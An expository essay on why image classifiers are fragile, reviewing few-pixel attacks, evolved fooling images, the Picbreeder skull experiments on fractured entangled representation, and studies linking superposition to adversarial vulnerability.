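There is little evidence about one-pixel attacks on the types of network that have become common since. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies published up to February 2026. Nearly all of them attacked convolutional networks, mostly on small or narrow datasets. The review found virtually no standardised measurements for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, or for the image half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. It rightly warns against concluding that these networks are either more or less vulnerable.

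Attacks with a few more pixels have become much stronger, mainly through better searching. According to *Pixle* (2022), the 2017 method with an allowance of five pixels fooled a ResNet-18 on 64.7 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-50 on 47.7 per cent of ImageNet images. The attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* changes a fixed number of pixels and repeatedly swaps some of them for others. The gradient suggests which pixels to swap and what colour to give the new ones, but the attack keeps a swap only if the network's output really moves towards a mistake. The paper compares this attack with three established ones. The table counts an image as correct only if it withstood all four:

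| Classifiers | Pixels changed | Images still correct |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard ResNet-18 | 5 | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10, standard ResNet-18 | 10 | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, nine networks hardened against L∞ or L2 attacks | 20 | 2.6–11.1% |
| CIFAR-10, two networks hardened against few-pixel attacks | 20 | 31.9% and 56.3% |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 20 | 15.0% |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 50 | 2.0% |
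| ImageNet, four networks hardened against L∞ attacks | 50 | 3.2–23.4% |

Changing five pixels is therefore enough to make an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier mislabel almost every image. The 2017 success rates probably also underestimate how often changing a single pixel works. An attacker could try all eight extreme colours at each of the 1,024 positions with 8,192 queries, fewer than the 12,400 to 20,000 that differential evolution used on average.

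The budget of 50 pixels on ImageNet is convenient because its maximum length, about 12.2, equals that of an 8/255 change to every value. The 23.4 per cent comes from the most resistant of the hardened ImageNet networks, a kind of transformer called XCiT. It is only one network and was trained differently from the standard ResNet-50, so it does not fill the gap that Morshed and colleagues describe.

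Protection against one kind of perturbation carries over only partly to another. Under a 20-pixel attack, two ResNet-50s hardened against L∞ attacks classified 14.8 and 16.9 per cent of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 15.0 per cent for a standard ResNet-50. If a cleaner representation removed a common cause of fragility, it should help against both kinds of attack, so an experiment on Stanley's prediction would be more convincing if it measured both.

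### Patterns far from any photograph

The stripes come from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014; presented at a conference in 2015). Clune later co-wrote the position paper that introduced FER. The three researchers had hoped to evolve recognisable pictures, but they mostly got "fooling images", which mean nothing to a person yet receive a high probability for some class.

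Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps the best image found so far for every class. It repeatedly picks one of these images, changes it at random and runs the network on the result. If the network gives the new image a higher probability for any class than it gave that class's current best, the new image replaces it. A changed version of the best "baseball" can therefore become the best "remote control" and evolve further from there.

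Nguyen and colleagues generated the images in two ways. The direct method starts with random noise and changes pixel values independently. The indirect method evolves small networks that map a pixel's coordinates to its colour, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. On MNIST, both methods reached a median confidence of 99.99 per cent within 200 generations. On ImageNet, with AlexNet as the target, the direct method reached a median of 21.59 per cent after 20,000 generations, although it passed 99 per cent for 45 of the 1,000 classes. The indirect method reached a median of 88.11 per cent after 5,000 generations, compared with AlexNet's median of 86.7 per cent on real photographs that it classified correctly.

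Many of the patterns contain a feature typical of the class. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. The feature is often repeated, and removing some of the copies slightly lowered the network's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that the network relies on local details and neglects the overall structure of objects. Yellow and black stripes could likewise be enough for the network to label an image "school bus", even without wheels or windows.

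These images are not adversarial examples, because nobody made them by slightly altering a photograph. In the explanation Nguyen and colleagues offered, a classifier has to divide the whole space of possible images among its classes, though training images occupy only a tiny part of it. The region for "school bus" can therefore extend far beyond any picture of a bus, and an image deep inside it can get a very high probability without a steep slope nearby. Such an image may even be harder to push into another class than a real photograph.

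Fooling images are also weak evidence about FER. A network could store "yellow and black stripes" once, separately from everything else, and use it as its only sign of a school bus. Stripes would then fool the network even though it represented this crude concept without fracture or entanglement. Separate runs of evolution did find different patterns for the same class, which looks a little like fracture. But a class can have several distinctive signs, and a well-organised network might respond to all of them.

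Some of the patterns worked on more than one network. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 64.4 per cent of the patterns evolved on either of them. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which differ in design, gave the same label to 17 to 21 per cent. The earliest adversarial perturbations also transferred only partly between networks.

The phenomenon also occurs in newer models that don't use a fixed list of classes. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, 2023) reports single images that CLIP matches strongly with many unrelated text descriptions.

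### A fooling image built one pixel at a time

*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) came closest to Stanley's illustration. Its method starts with a black image and makes 50,000 tries per class. Each try sets one of the three colour channels of a random pixel to a random value, and the method keeps the change only if it raises the probability of the target class.

The method worked on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. It changed between 1.25 and 3.62 per cent of the pixels, and the median confidence in the target class was 96.85, 98.02 and 99.61 per cent, respectively. The transformer was the easiest to fool. Other researchers had earlier tried to do the same with only a handful of pixels, and had succeeded on small datasets but failed on ImageNet.

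On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, 1.25 to 3.62 per cent is roughly 600 to 1,800 pixels. No single one of them turns a blank image into a confident "school bus". But every successful run that begins with another class in the lead must include a step at which changing one pixel value puts the target class first, so that a few coloured dots are now labelled "school bus". Only the top label changes abruptly at that step, while confidence builds up over many small gains. Gupta and colleagues attribute the method's success partly to the smoothness of the networks' output, because a search that accepts only improvements needs small changes to the image to raise the confidence gradually.

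### Retraining on fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues tried to make networks resist fooling images by training them to put such images in a separate class. This did not help on MNIST, even after fifteen rounds with new fooling images added each time. Evolution still found unrecognisable images that the network classified as digits, with a median confidence of 99.15 per cent in the last round. On ImageNet, they trained a new AlexNet with 9,000 fooling images as an extra class, and after this single round the median confidence that evolution could reach fell from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent.

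The new network had probably learned to recognise the style of the images. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred on a website using the same kind of coordinate-based network, and it put 45 of them in the "fooling" class. Such a network is harder to fool with these patterns but may not have a better concept of a school bus.

Gupta and colleagues repeated the remedy with 10,000 training images but adjusted only the last layer. The 2014 study's evolutionary method, run for the same number of generations, still reached a median of 83.97 per cent on AlexNet, down from 90.81. Their own pixel-by-pixel method, with up to 150,000 tries, reached at least 97 per cent on all three networks. They concluded that fine-tuning offers little protection, but their result applies only to fine-tuning the last layer, which left the representation below it unchanged.

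The contrast with the 2014 result suggests that the deeper layers matter, as one would expect if the fault lies in the representation. But the experiments also differed in other details, and retraining the deeper layers may just have let the network learn the style of the patterns. Neither group measured whether retraining made the representation less fractured or entangled.

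## Two networks that draw the same skull

Calling a network's representation fractured requires comparing it with a cleaner network that does the same job. Kumar and colleagues found such cleaner networks in an old collection of very small networks that draw pictures, including one of a skull. They trained a second network to draw the same skull and compared the insides of the two. This comparison is their main evidence for fractured entangled representation (FER). It also creates a difficulty for Stanley's remark, because two networks should be about equally easy to fool wherever they give the same outputs.

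### How a network draws a skull

The skull networks are compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs), which draw a picture one pixel at a time. For each pixel, the network takes the coordinates x and y (each between −1 and 1), the distance from the centre (d = 1.4√(x² + y²)) and a constant 1, and it outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness.

An image classifier takes a whole picture as a single input, whereas the skull is the CPPN's output for all positions. An attack on the CPPN would therefore have to change the coordinates it receives, not the pixels of the skull. This arrangement is very useful for studying representations because each hidden neuron also has an activity level at every position, and one can draw those levels as an image.

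The first skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then made the next generation by randomly changing the weights in the parents' networks and sometimes adding neurons or connections. Users could publish a picture for others to breed further, and most had no target in mind. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical somewhere between the 20th and 36th iterations, and looked like a face before they looked like a skull.

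Different neurons in these networks also apply different functions. A Gaussian, for example, has the same value at x and −x, so a single Gaussian neuron can make a pattern symmetrical.

### Training the second network

Kumar and colleagues first tried to train a copy of the skull network with its original wiring but new random weights. They used gradient descent, which repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, but all three attempts got stuck.

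They then converted the Picbreeder network into an ordinary layered one, in which every neuron receives input only from the layer before. Where a connection in the original skipped several layers, they added neurons that copy the value from one layer to the next. The converted network computes exactly what the original did. Its weights are one possible setting of the new architecture, so a clean solution was available to gradient descent.

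Finally, they gave this architecture random weights and trained it to match the skull at 256 by 256 pixels. Training took 100,000 steps, each using all 65,536 pixels. The finished picture looks identical to the original.

### Neuron images and weight sweeps

The two networks look very different inside. The converted Picbreeder network has only 24 distinct neuron images, and the rest are copies carried forward. Left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's neuron images are an irregular patchwork of fine detail that doesn't resemble a skull, and symmetry appears only in the final output.

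Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time by increasing amounts and redrew the picture, a procedure they call a weight sweep. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network opens the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink, but every weight in the trained network distorts the picture in some meaningless way. Stanley gave the examples of a dent in one cheek and an eye that disappears in his interview on The Jim Rutt Show.

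The same contrast appears with a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the Picbreeder apple network swings the stem without changing the rest of the apple. In the trained apple network, weights that change the size of the fruit also change the stem, which is an example of entanglement. The trained skull and butterfly networks illustrate fracture, because they build the two similar halves of each image separately.

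The disorder might come from the networks' mixture of Gaussians, sines and other functions. To check, the researchers trained networks whose units only replace negative values with zero (ReLU networks), and the disorder persisted. The neuron images in the ReLU skull show skull shapes overlaid with erratic fine patterns that cancel out by the last layer. This is the closest the experiment comes to Rutt's picture of "cancellations".

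The second objection is that the trained network may contain clean features that no single neuron represents, which looking at neurons one by one would miss. Kumar and colleagues redrew each layer along its principal components, the directions in which its activity varies most. The redrawn layers looked slightly more orderly but still far less clean than the Picbreeder network. They also swept whole columns of weights in random directions, which amounts to sweeping one weight after a random rotation of the layer. The Picbreeder pictures again changed in meaningful ways, while the trained network's pictures again lost their coherence.

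### Criticism, and a follow-up by other researchers

A Hacker News commenter was not satisfied with the second check, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The commenter expected that linear probes (simple classifiers that try to read a property from a layer's activity) or a sparse autoencoder would reveal meaningful features. Akarsh Kumar, the paper's first author, responded by citing the experiments with rotated layers. The commenter replied that no single linear transformation can solve the problem. That is correct if a layer stores more features than it has neurons, because a rotation gives only as many directions as there are neurons.

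Probes would be worth trying, but the weight sweeps test more directly whether the network draws both eyes with a shared mechanism. A probe might recover the position of both eyes from a layer even if the network draws each eye separately.

Another commenter objected that FER has no mathematical definition and so comes down to the researchers' taste in pictures. Stanley addressed this kind of complaint in the interview. He agreed that a measure would help but thought the pictures show a problem without one. He also warned against using compression as the measure, since a network that keeps its parts well separated may be less compressed than one that doesn't. His defence is reasonable for the skull comparison, where the difference is hard to miss. It doesn't help anyone decide which of two image classifiers is more fractured, because a picture can't fully show what a classifier's neuron does.

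The experiment is also limited by the size of its networks, which Stanley put at "dozens to hundreds of connections." He conceded that one cannot jump from there to models with billions. The two skull networks also differ in more than the training algorithm, since people selected the ancestors of one and it grew from a simpler network. The experiment therefore does not isolate gradient descent as the cause of the fracture. According to Kumar and colleagues, an earlier study that used NEAT without human guidance to reproduce Picbreeder images also ended up with bloated networks.

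Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, looked for conditions under which gradient descent gives a cleaner result. When they kept the Picbreeder network's wiring and trained the remaining weights from scratch, some neurons learned symmetrical patterns. They also took a trained network with 5,477 weights, repeatedly removed neurons that closely resembled others in the same layer, and retrained what was left. This reduced the network to 343 weights and made its neuron images more regular.

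They scored each network by slightly changing every non-zero weight, one at a time, and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed a skull. The score is the share of weights for which the answer was yes. With the same number of weights, networks from three standard pruning methods scored 0, while networks from their own method always scored above 0 and scored higher with better optimisers. The score also peaked at a particular number of layers for each picture. Gradient descent therefore seems able to find partly clean solutions if the architecture favours them. Sheppard and colleagues try to encourage such solutions with an additional training loss, an approach they call unified factored organizers.

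### Equal outputs mean nearly equal sensitivity

Suppose the two skull networks, f and g, never differ in brightness by more than e at any pixel. If one moves from position p to position q, the changes in their outputs can differ by at most 2e:

|[f(q) − f(p)] − [g(q) − g(p)]| ≤ 2e

With e = 0.01, a step that changes the brightness by 0.30 in the Picbreeder network changes it by 0.28 to 0.32 in the trained network, however tangled the trained network is. If someone turned both networks into classifiers that label each position "bone" or "background", a small shift in position would fool them almost equally often.

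This argument has a small gap. Training set the output only at the pixels, which are about 0.008 apart, so the trained network could in principle have steep ripples between them. Drawing both skulls at a higher resolution would reveal any such ripples.

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, makes the same point more formally. He considers all the changes to a model's internals that preserve its observed outputs. Only some of these also preserve how the model responds when one of its mechanisms is edited. On his account, FER lies in the difference between these two sets, so a fractured model can match a clean one on every observation and still respond differently to an edit. The paper is purely theoretical, and an adversarial attack changes the network's input rather than editing a mechanism.

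FER alone therefore does not imply fragility. Stanley's prediction needs a further premise, and one candidate is Kumar and colleagues' suggestion that FER causes harm where training data are sparse. The skull experiment did not meet that condition, because its training set contained every pixel.

Image classifiers, by contrast, are trained on a tiny fraction of their possible inputs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, but there are about 10^7,398 possible images of that size. Because images have so many dimensions, training data are sparse even very close to real photographs, where adversarial examples lie. If an attacker raises or lowers each of the 3,072 values in one photograph by the same tiny amount, there are 2^3,072, or about 10^925, possible results, and ordinary training checks the network's answer on practically none of them.

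Sparse data are not enough either, because they leave clean networks unchecked as well. A clean network can also be very steep. Setting the slope of the hand-built |x| network to 1,000 makes its output extremely sensitive without adding any fracture or entanglement. The premise has to be that fractured networks tend to be steeper than clean ones where training leaves them unchecked.

The |x| networks offer some support for this, since the trained ones went wrong outside the range of their training points and the hand-built one did not. However, an attack on a photograph moves it a short distance across thousands of dimensions, rather than a long distance along one. It is also unclear how often a clean representation of real photographs would extrapolate the way people expect.

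### Changing weights and changing inputs

The most striking evidence for FER comes from changing weights, but an attacker changes inputs. In the first layer, the two are partly interchangeable. If W is the matrix of weights, b the biases (constants added to each neuron's sum) and δ a change to the input x, then

W(x + δ) + b = Wx + (b + Wδ)

Every change to the input therefore has the same effect as some change to the biases, but the reverse is not generally true. The skull network has only three inputs that vary, so Wδ can produce only a three-dimensional set of bias changes, however many neurons there are. In a network with more inputs than first-layer neurons, such as a digit classifier with 784 pixels and 100 neurons, some change to the input can usually have the same effect as any given change to the biases, though it may have to be large. Most sweeps change weights in later layers,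 where this equation does not apply directly.

One can also compare the slopes. Let g now stand for the list of slopes of the output with respect to each first-layer neuron's sum. The slope with respect to the first-layer weights then has size ‖g‖ × ‖x‖, and the slope with respect to the inputs is Wᵀg. It follows that

input slope ≤ ‖W‖ × (weight slope) / ‖x‖

where ‖W‖ is the most that the first layer can amplify a change. A network whose output barely responds to small changes in its first-layer weights cannot respond strongly to small changes in its input, unless ‖W‖ is large or ‖x‖ is small. This gives some reason to expect a link between robustness and "flat minima", which are solutions whose error hardly rises when the weights change a little. But the bound describes slopes at a single point, so it need not hold over the whole distance of an attack.

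The bound also holds in only one direction, because a network can be very sensitive to changes in its weights without being very sensitive to changes in its input. Suppose one network copies its input x to its output through one hidden neuron, and another copies x to two hidden neurons and outputs 51 times the first minus 50 times the second. Both networks output x. Raising the first hidden neuron's incoming weight by 1 per cent raises the output by 1 per cent in the first network and by 51 per cent in the second, but raising x itself by 1 per cent raises both outputs by 1 per cent.

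The second network contains a lot of cancellation, which a weight sweep would reveal but an attacker couldn't exploit. Both of its large terms depend on the same input, so they always cancel. In the earlier example with two neighbouring pixels, 50a and −50b depended on different inputs, so an attacker could change one without the other. Cancellation is dangerous when it relies on a regularity in the training data that an attacker can break. Photographs have many such regularities because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

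The sweeps are also limited as evidence about attacks because they mainly compare the kind of change a weight produces rather than the size of that change. Opening the skull's mouth alters many pixels considerably, but it counts as a good result because the picture is still a skull, whereas a classifier has to keep its output almost constant.

Further training better shows where the difference between the networks matters, because it changes their weights. Lehman and Stanley trained both kinds of network to open and then close the skull's mouth for 30 cycles, using only the region around the mouth. The Picbreeder network kept the rest of the face intact, while the ordinary network gradually corrupted it. When the training used a large X painted on one side of the skull instead of an open mouth, both kinds deteriorated badly. The cleaner representation helped only with changes that suited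 it, so it may not protect a classifier from an attacker, who can choose changes that don't.

### A test with inconsistent coordinates

In the skull networks, x and y determine the distance d, and an attacker could break this regularity. Although d is redundant, it is included to make radial symmetry easier to produce, according to *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), which describes a reconstruction of Picbreeder.

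At x = 0.3 and y = 0.4, d is always 0.7, but an experimenter could enter 0.72 instead. No pixel has this combination of coordinates, so training never fixed the colour there and Picbreeder's users never saw it. The two networks agree on every consistent input but may respond quite differently to this one. By the equation above, adding 0.02 to d at every pixel has the same effect as a particular change to the first layer's biases.

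This suggests a small test of Stanley's prediction that takes little compute: shift d by up to a fixed amount at each pixel, record the largest change in colour, and compare the Picbreeder network with several trained ones, including ReLU networks. If the trained networks were clearly steeper, this would support the idea that FER makes networks fragile outside their training data when they are equally accurate on the picture itself. If they were not, the missing premise would look doubtful, at least for networks of this size.

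Impossible coordinates have no correct colour, so the test can measure how steeply the output changes but not whether it is wrong. A clean network that uses d to draw the round outline of the skull should respond to a change in d. A fair comparison would allow for this, perhaps by also measuring how much each network responds when x, y and d change together. A single redundant input is also a poor imitation of a photograph. Adding more inputs that depend on x and y, and retraining, would show whether any difference grows with their number. The Picbreeder network would need a clean counterpart with the same additional inputs, which might be the hardest part.

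### Are real vision models fractured?

Even if FER made small networks fragile, it could explain adversarial examples only if real classifiers have it. Kumar and colleagues offer indirect evidence from larger models. In 2025, for example, they asked GPT-4o for an image of an ape holding up a hand with an extra thumb. All three attempts were wrong, but the model drew a man with an extra thumb correctly every time. They took this as a hint that the model had no single procedure for adding a thumb. This is plausible, but the model had presumably seen many more pictures of human hands than of apes' hands, and behaviour alone can't show how many mechanisms produced it.

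In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) looked for fracture directly in the representations of 46 vision models, including ordinary supervised classifiers and CLIP. Among other things, they asked whether a model encodes the step from two to three the same way for handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres.

For each kind of picture, the researchers matched images showing two with similar images showing three and subtracted one image's final-layer representation from the other's. If the differences point in roughly the same direction, the model has a consistent direction for "one more". They then tested whether the direction for one kind of picture, such as fingers, also fits another, such as digits. The fragmentation score is the share of these pairings in which the fit is no better than for randomly chosen images. Four kinds of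 picture give 12 pairings, because the test runs both ways.

A supervised vision transformer failed in 8 of the 12, a score of 0.67, although it had a consistent direction within each kind. CLIP scored 0. For the change from clean to dirty, across carpets, kitchens, pools and rooms, the supervised model scored 0.92 and CLIP scored 0.08. Even with a score of 0, CLIP's directions for "one more" overlap detectably but are far from being a single shared direction. The average cosine between its directions and differences for numbers was 0.51 to 0.74 within one kind of picture and 0.08 to 0.29 between kinds, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

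Across all 46 models, the amount of sharing depended heavily on the concept:

| Change | Pairings with a detectable shared direction |
|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 94.6% |
| Clean to dirty | 51.8% |
| Two to three | 46.9% |
| Dry to wet | 18.3% |

This is good evidence that something like fracture occurs in real vision models, including supervised classifiers. But it concerns directions in the final layer, and Sonthalia and colleagues did not study the mechanisms that produce them. Two mechanisms could contribute to one direction, or a single mechanism could produce different directions for different kinds of picture. The score also does not measure entanglement.

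The pattern in the table fits poorly with FER as an explanation of adversarial examples. Attacks on image classifiers typically change the predicted object class, such as from dog to cat, yet object classes showed the least fragmentation. If fracture in the final layer made classifiers fragile, they should be easier to fool about dryness than about dogs. FER could still be the explanation, because training a classifier to give all dogs the same label may force their representations to share a direction in the final layer, whatever happens in earlier layers. Checking that would require a similar score for the earlier layers.

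Sonthalia and colleagues did not run adversarial attacks on any of the models. Doing so would show whether robust accuracy falls as fragmentation rises, but CLIP and the supervised classifiers also differ in their training data and objectives. Comparing models with the same training data and objective would make the result much easier to interpret.

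## Small networks that store more features than they have dimensions

Superposition, unlike the skull networks, gives a reason why a tangled network should respond more steeply to its input than a clean one. Because the features' directions overlap, an attacker can change the score of one feature by altering others, and researchers can calculate this effect. They have studied it in networks so small that they know every feature in advance. The most detailed experiments are in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the paper mentioned earlier for its failed attacks on perpendicular classes. A revised version, with a new title, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

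### The interference formula

Suppose an input contains k features with strengths a₁ to a_k. A layer with m dimensions gives each feature i a direction vᵢ of length 1. The layer's activity is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k

The next layer reads feature j by taking the dot product of h with v_j. Since v_j · v_j = 1, the result is

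score of j = a_j + Σ aᵢ (v_j · vᵢ), summed over all other features i

The first term is the true strength of the feature, and the sum is the interference. Each v_j · vᵢ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 0 if they are perpendicular, 1 if they are the same and −1 if they are opposite. If k is larger than m, some of the cosines must be nonzero.

Interference does little harm on ordinary inputs if the features are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent from any given input. If each feature is present in one input in 20, independently of the others, two particular features occur together in only one input in 400. A network trained on such data can gain more from storing extra features than it loses through occasional mistakes. An attacker can make features that rarely occur together do so by adding a little of several at once.

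### Four features in two dimensions

A layer with two dimensions can store four features in the directions right, up, left and down. The classifier's answer is the feature with the largest score. The right and left features point in opposite directions, so each subtracts its strength from the other's score, and so do the up and down features.

| | Feature 1 (right) | Feature 2 (up) | Feature 3 (left) | Feature 4 (down) |
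|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original strength | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Original score | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Change | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| New strength | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| New score | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The change has a length of 0.10 and makes the first two scores equal. A slightly larger change in the same direction makes the classifier output "feature 2", although feature 1 is still clearly the strongest. Lowering feature 1 and raising feature 2 would help an attacker in any network. Raising feature 3 helps only because it cancels part of feature 1, and lowering feature 4 helps only because feature 4 was cancelling part of feature 2.

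In a layer with four dimensions, each feature can have its own direction, perpendicular to the others, and the scores equal the true strengths. The shortest change that makes the scores of features 1 and 2 equal lowers one by 0.1 and raises the other by 0.1, for a total length of 0.141. The true strengths are then equal too, so an attacker can change the network's answer only by changing the correct answer as well.

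So superposition shortens the attack by a factor of √2 here. More generally, if k directions spread evenly over m dimensions and the two competing features are perpendicular, the factor is √(k/m) for the same gap between their scores. This grows slowly, so a tenfold reduction would take 100 features per dimension, at least in a single layer. Gorton and Lewis argue that the effect compounds from layer to layer, in which case a deep network might need much less superposition in each layer.

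### Three features in a plane

Not every overlap creates this weakness. Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores three features at angles of 120° to one another. The cosine between any two of them is −½, so

score of j = a_j − ½ (sum of the other two) = 1.5 a_j − ½ (a₁ + a₂ + a₃)

The last term is the same for all three features, so the scores always have the same order as the true strengths. For strengths of 1, 0.8 and 0.1, the scores are 0.55, 0.25 and −0.8. The layer has more features than dimensions, and all of them interfere, but the interference doesn't help an attacker.

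The same holds for four features that point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron in three dimensions, and for any larger number of features spaced equally in one fewer dimension. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes this as, in a sense, the "minimal possible superposition". The layer loses only the overall strength of the features. Whether an arrangement is safe also depends on the task, because this loss doesn't affect a classifier that picks the largest score but does affect a network that has to report the strength of each feature.

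Stevinson and colleagues compare two other ways to fit three classes into a plane. In both, class 1 points right and class 2 points up. If class 3 points up and to the right, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't change class 3's inputs. If class 3 points down and to the right, lowering its inputs is the most effective part of the attack. Both arrangements have two dimensions, so the number of dimensions alone cannot determine which attacks work. Even in the first arrangement, an attacker who wants class 3 to overtake class 1 gains more by raising class 2's inputs than by raising class 3's.

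### The first experiment

Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, were the first to test the link in a trained network. Their network compresses a list of feature strengths x into fewer dimensions and then tries to restore it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The biases b can be negative, which lets the network discard weak false signals. When every feature was usually present, the network stored only as many features as it had dimensions. As the researchers made the features sparser, it stored more, often in opposite pairs like those in the example above.

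They then looked for the most damaging perturbation at most a tenth as long as the average input. As superposition formed, vulnerability more than tripled, closely following the number of features per dimension. They calculated the attacks directly from WᵀW because an ordinary gradient search had trouble with very sparse data, where most of the outputs were zero and had no gradient to follow.

Elhage and colleagues point out that more data may not reduce vulnerability, because superposition is the best solution to this task even with unlimited data. But they hesitate to say how much superposition contributes to the fragility of real networks. Their experiment also varied superposition by changing the data, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. When Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with a stronger attack, vulnerability dipped where the features formed opposite pairs, which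 is further evidence that how the features are arranged matters.

### A task with a known correct answer

Stevinson and colleagues designed a classification task in which they could recalculate the correct answer after every attack. The input is a list of numbers divided into k equal groups, one for each class. Each number is either zero or a random value between 0 and 1, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. The network compresses the list into m dimensions and computes a score for each class from them. In the main version, the network has no ReLU and no biases, so everything before the softmax is linear.

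An attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct answer, which was the group with the largest sum. Researchers could check that the correct answer had stayed the same, whereas with photographs they have to assume that a small change doesn't affect it.

The network learned nearly the same direction for all the numbers in a group, so each class had one direction in the compressed layer. The first version of the paper reports how networks with two dimensions coped with different numbers of classes:

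| Classes stored in two dimensions | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy (budget 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 88.1% |
| 6 | 99.7% | 75.4% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 56.3% |

Ordinary accuracy hardly changed, so this comes close to the first of the four tests, which is whether cleaner networks are harder to fool at equal accuracy. But the networks' tasks were not equally hard. With more classes, the two largest sums are usually closer together, and that alone makes the answer easier to change.

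A comparison in the revised version makes it unlikely that this explains the whole decline. At a budget of 0.2, networks with eight classes in two dimensions had a robust accuracy of 11.1 per cent, while those with ten classes in five dimensions had 87.2 per cent, despite having more classes.

In another experiment, the researchers forced one class to stay perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between two of the other classes left that class's inputs unchanged. The formula implies this, because a perpendicular feature adds nothing to the other scores.

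### Predicting the best attack

The third test was whether someone who knows the tangle can write down a damaging perturbation in advance. Stevinson and colleagues proved a proposition that does this for their linear network. Let W_e be the matrix that compresses the input, and let w_j be the direction from which the network reads the score of class j. A perturbation δ changes the lead of class k over class j by

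(w_k − w_j) · W_e δ

For a given length of δ, this is largest when δ points in the direction

W_eᵀ (w_k − w_j)

The best change to input i is therefore proportional to vᵢ · (w_k − w_j), where vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores that input. In the four-feature example, w₂ − w₁ points up and to the left. Its dot products with right, up, left and down are −1, 1, 1 and −1, which match the signs of the perturbation in the table.

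The proposition covers only comparisons between two classes. In that example, an attacker who wants to turn feature 1 into feature 3 has to move the activity from right to left, and feature 2 scores highest along the way.

To check the prediction, the researchers used projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that takes many small steps along the gradient and shortens the perturbation whenever it exceeds the budget. They measured the cosine between each successful perturbation and the predicted one:

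| Classes | Dimensions | PGD and prediction | Random perturbation and prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because, in a linear network, W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j) is the gradient of one class's lead over another. An attack that follows the gradient has to end up close to it, whether or not the features overlap. The revised version also tried two attacks that do not calculate gradients. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, their cosines with the prediction were 0.79 and 0.55. Different kinds of search therefore find the same weakness, but they all look for steep directions, and in this network the steepest direction is the same everywhere.

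The failed attacks on perpendicular classes and the fall in robust accuracy as the layer gets more crowded are better evidence that superposition causes the weakness. The proposition is mainly useful for explaining these results. It shows that the inputs for unrelated classes contribute to an attack in proportion to how much their directions overlap with those of the two classes in question.

### Why attacks transfer

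Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that adversarial examples transfer between networks. This would be hard to explain if each network's features overlapped in their own random way, but Stevinson and colleagues found that the data can force different networks to arrange their features alike.

They trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights on three kinds of data. In the first, all features occurred independently. In the second, features occurred in pairs. In the third, the classes formed a ring, and neighbours on the ring tended to be active together. To see how similar two networks' arrangements were, the researchers compared the angles between all their feature directions. With seven classes in two dimensions, the first version of the paper reports:

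| Training data | Similarity of arrangements | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent features | 0.23 | 18% |
| Paired features | 0.47 | 32% |
| Classes in a ring | 0.88 | 94% |

In the revised version, transfer rose from 5 to 98 per cent as the arrangements became more similar. This probably happens because training keeps features that often occur together from interfering with each other, and the more such constraints the data impose, the fewer arrangements remain. Rotating a whole arrangement leaves every angle within it the same, and a second proposition in the paper shows that the best attacks then stay the same too.

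Transfer therefore doesn't count against Stanley's proposal. But the experiment doesn't show that transfer between real image classifiers arises this way, and one of the researchers' observations suggests a limit. They adapted a vision transformer pretrained on millions of photographs to CIFAR-10 and compressed its last layer. Its accuracy was close to 100 per cent, and the ten classes were about equally far apart, in an order that varied at random from run to run. If shared arrangements explain transfer, attacks that exploit this layer should transfer poorly between such networks.

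### A vision transformer with a narrow last layer

Nobody knows the true features of a real image classifier, so Stevinson and colleagues used its classes, which are known. They inserted a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the output of a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so if the bottleneck has fewer than nine dimensions, the class directions have to overlap in a way that can do harm.

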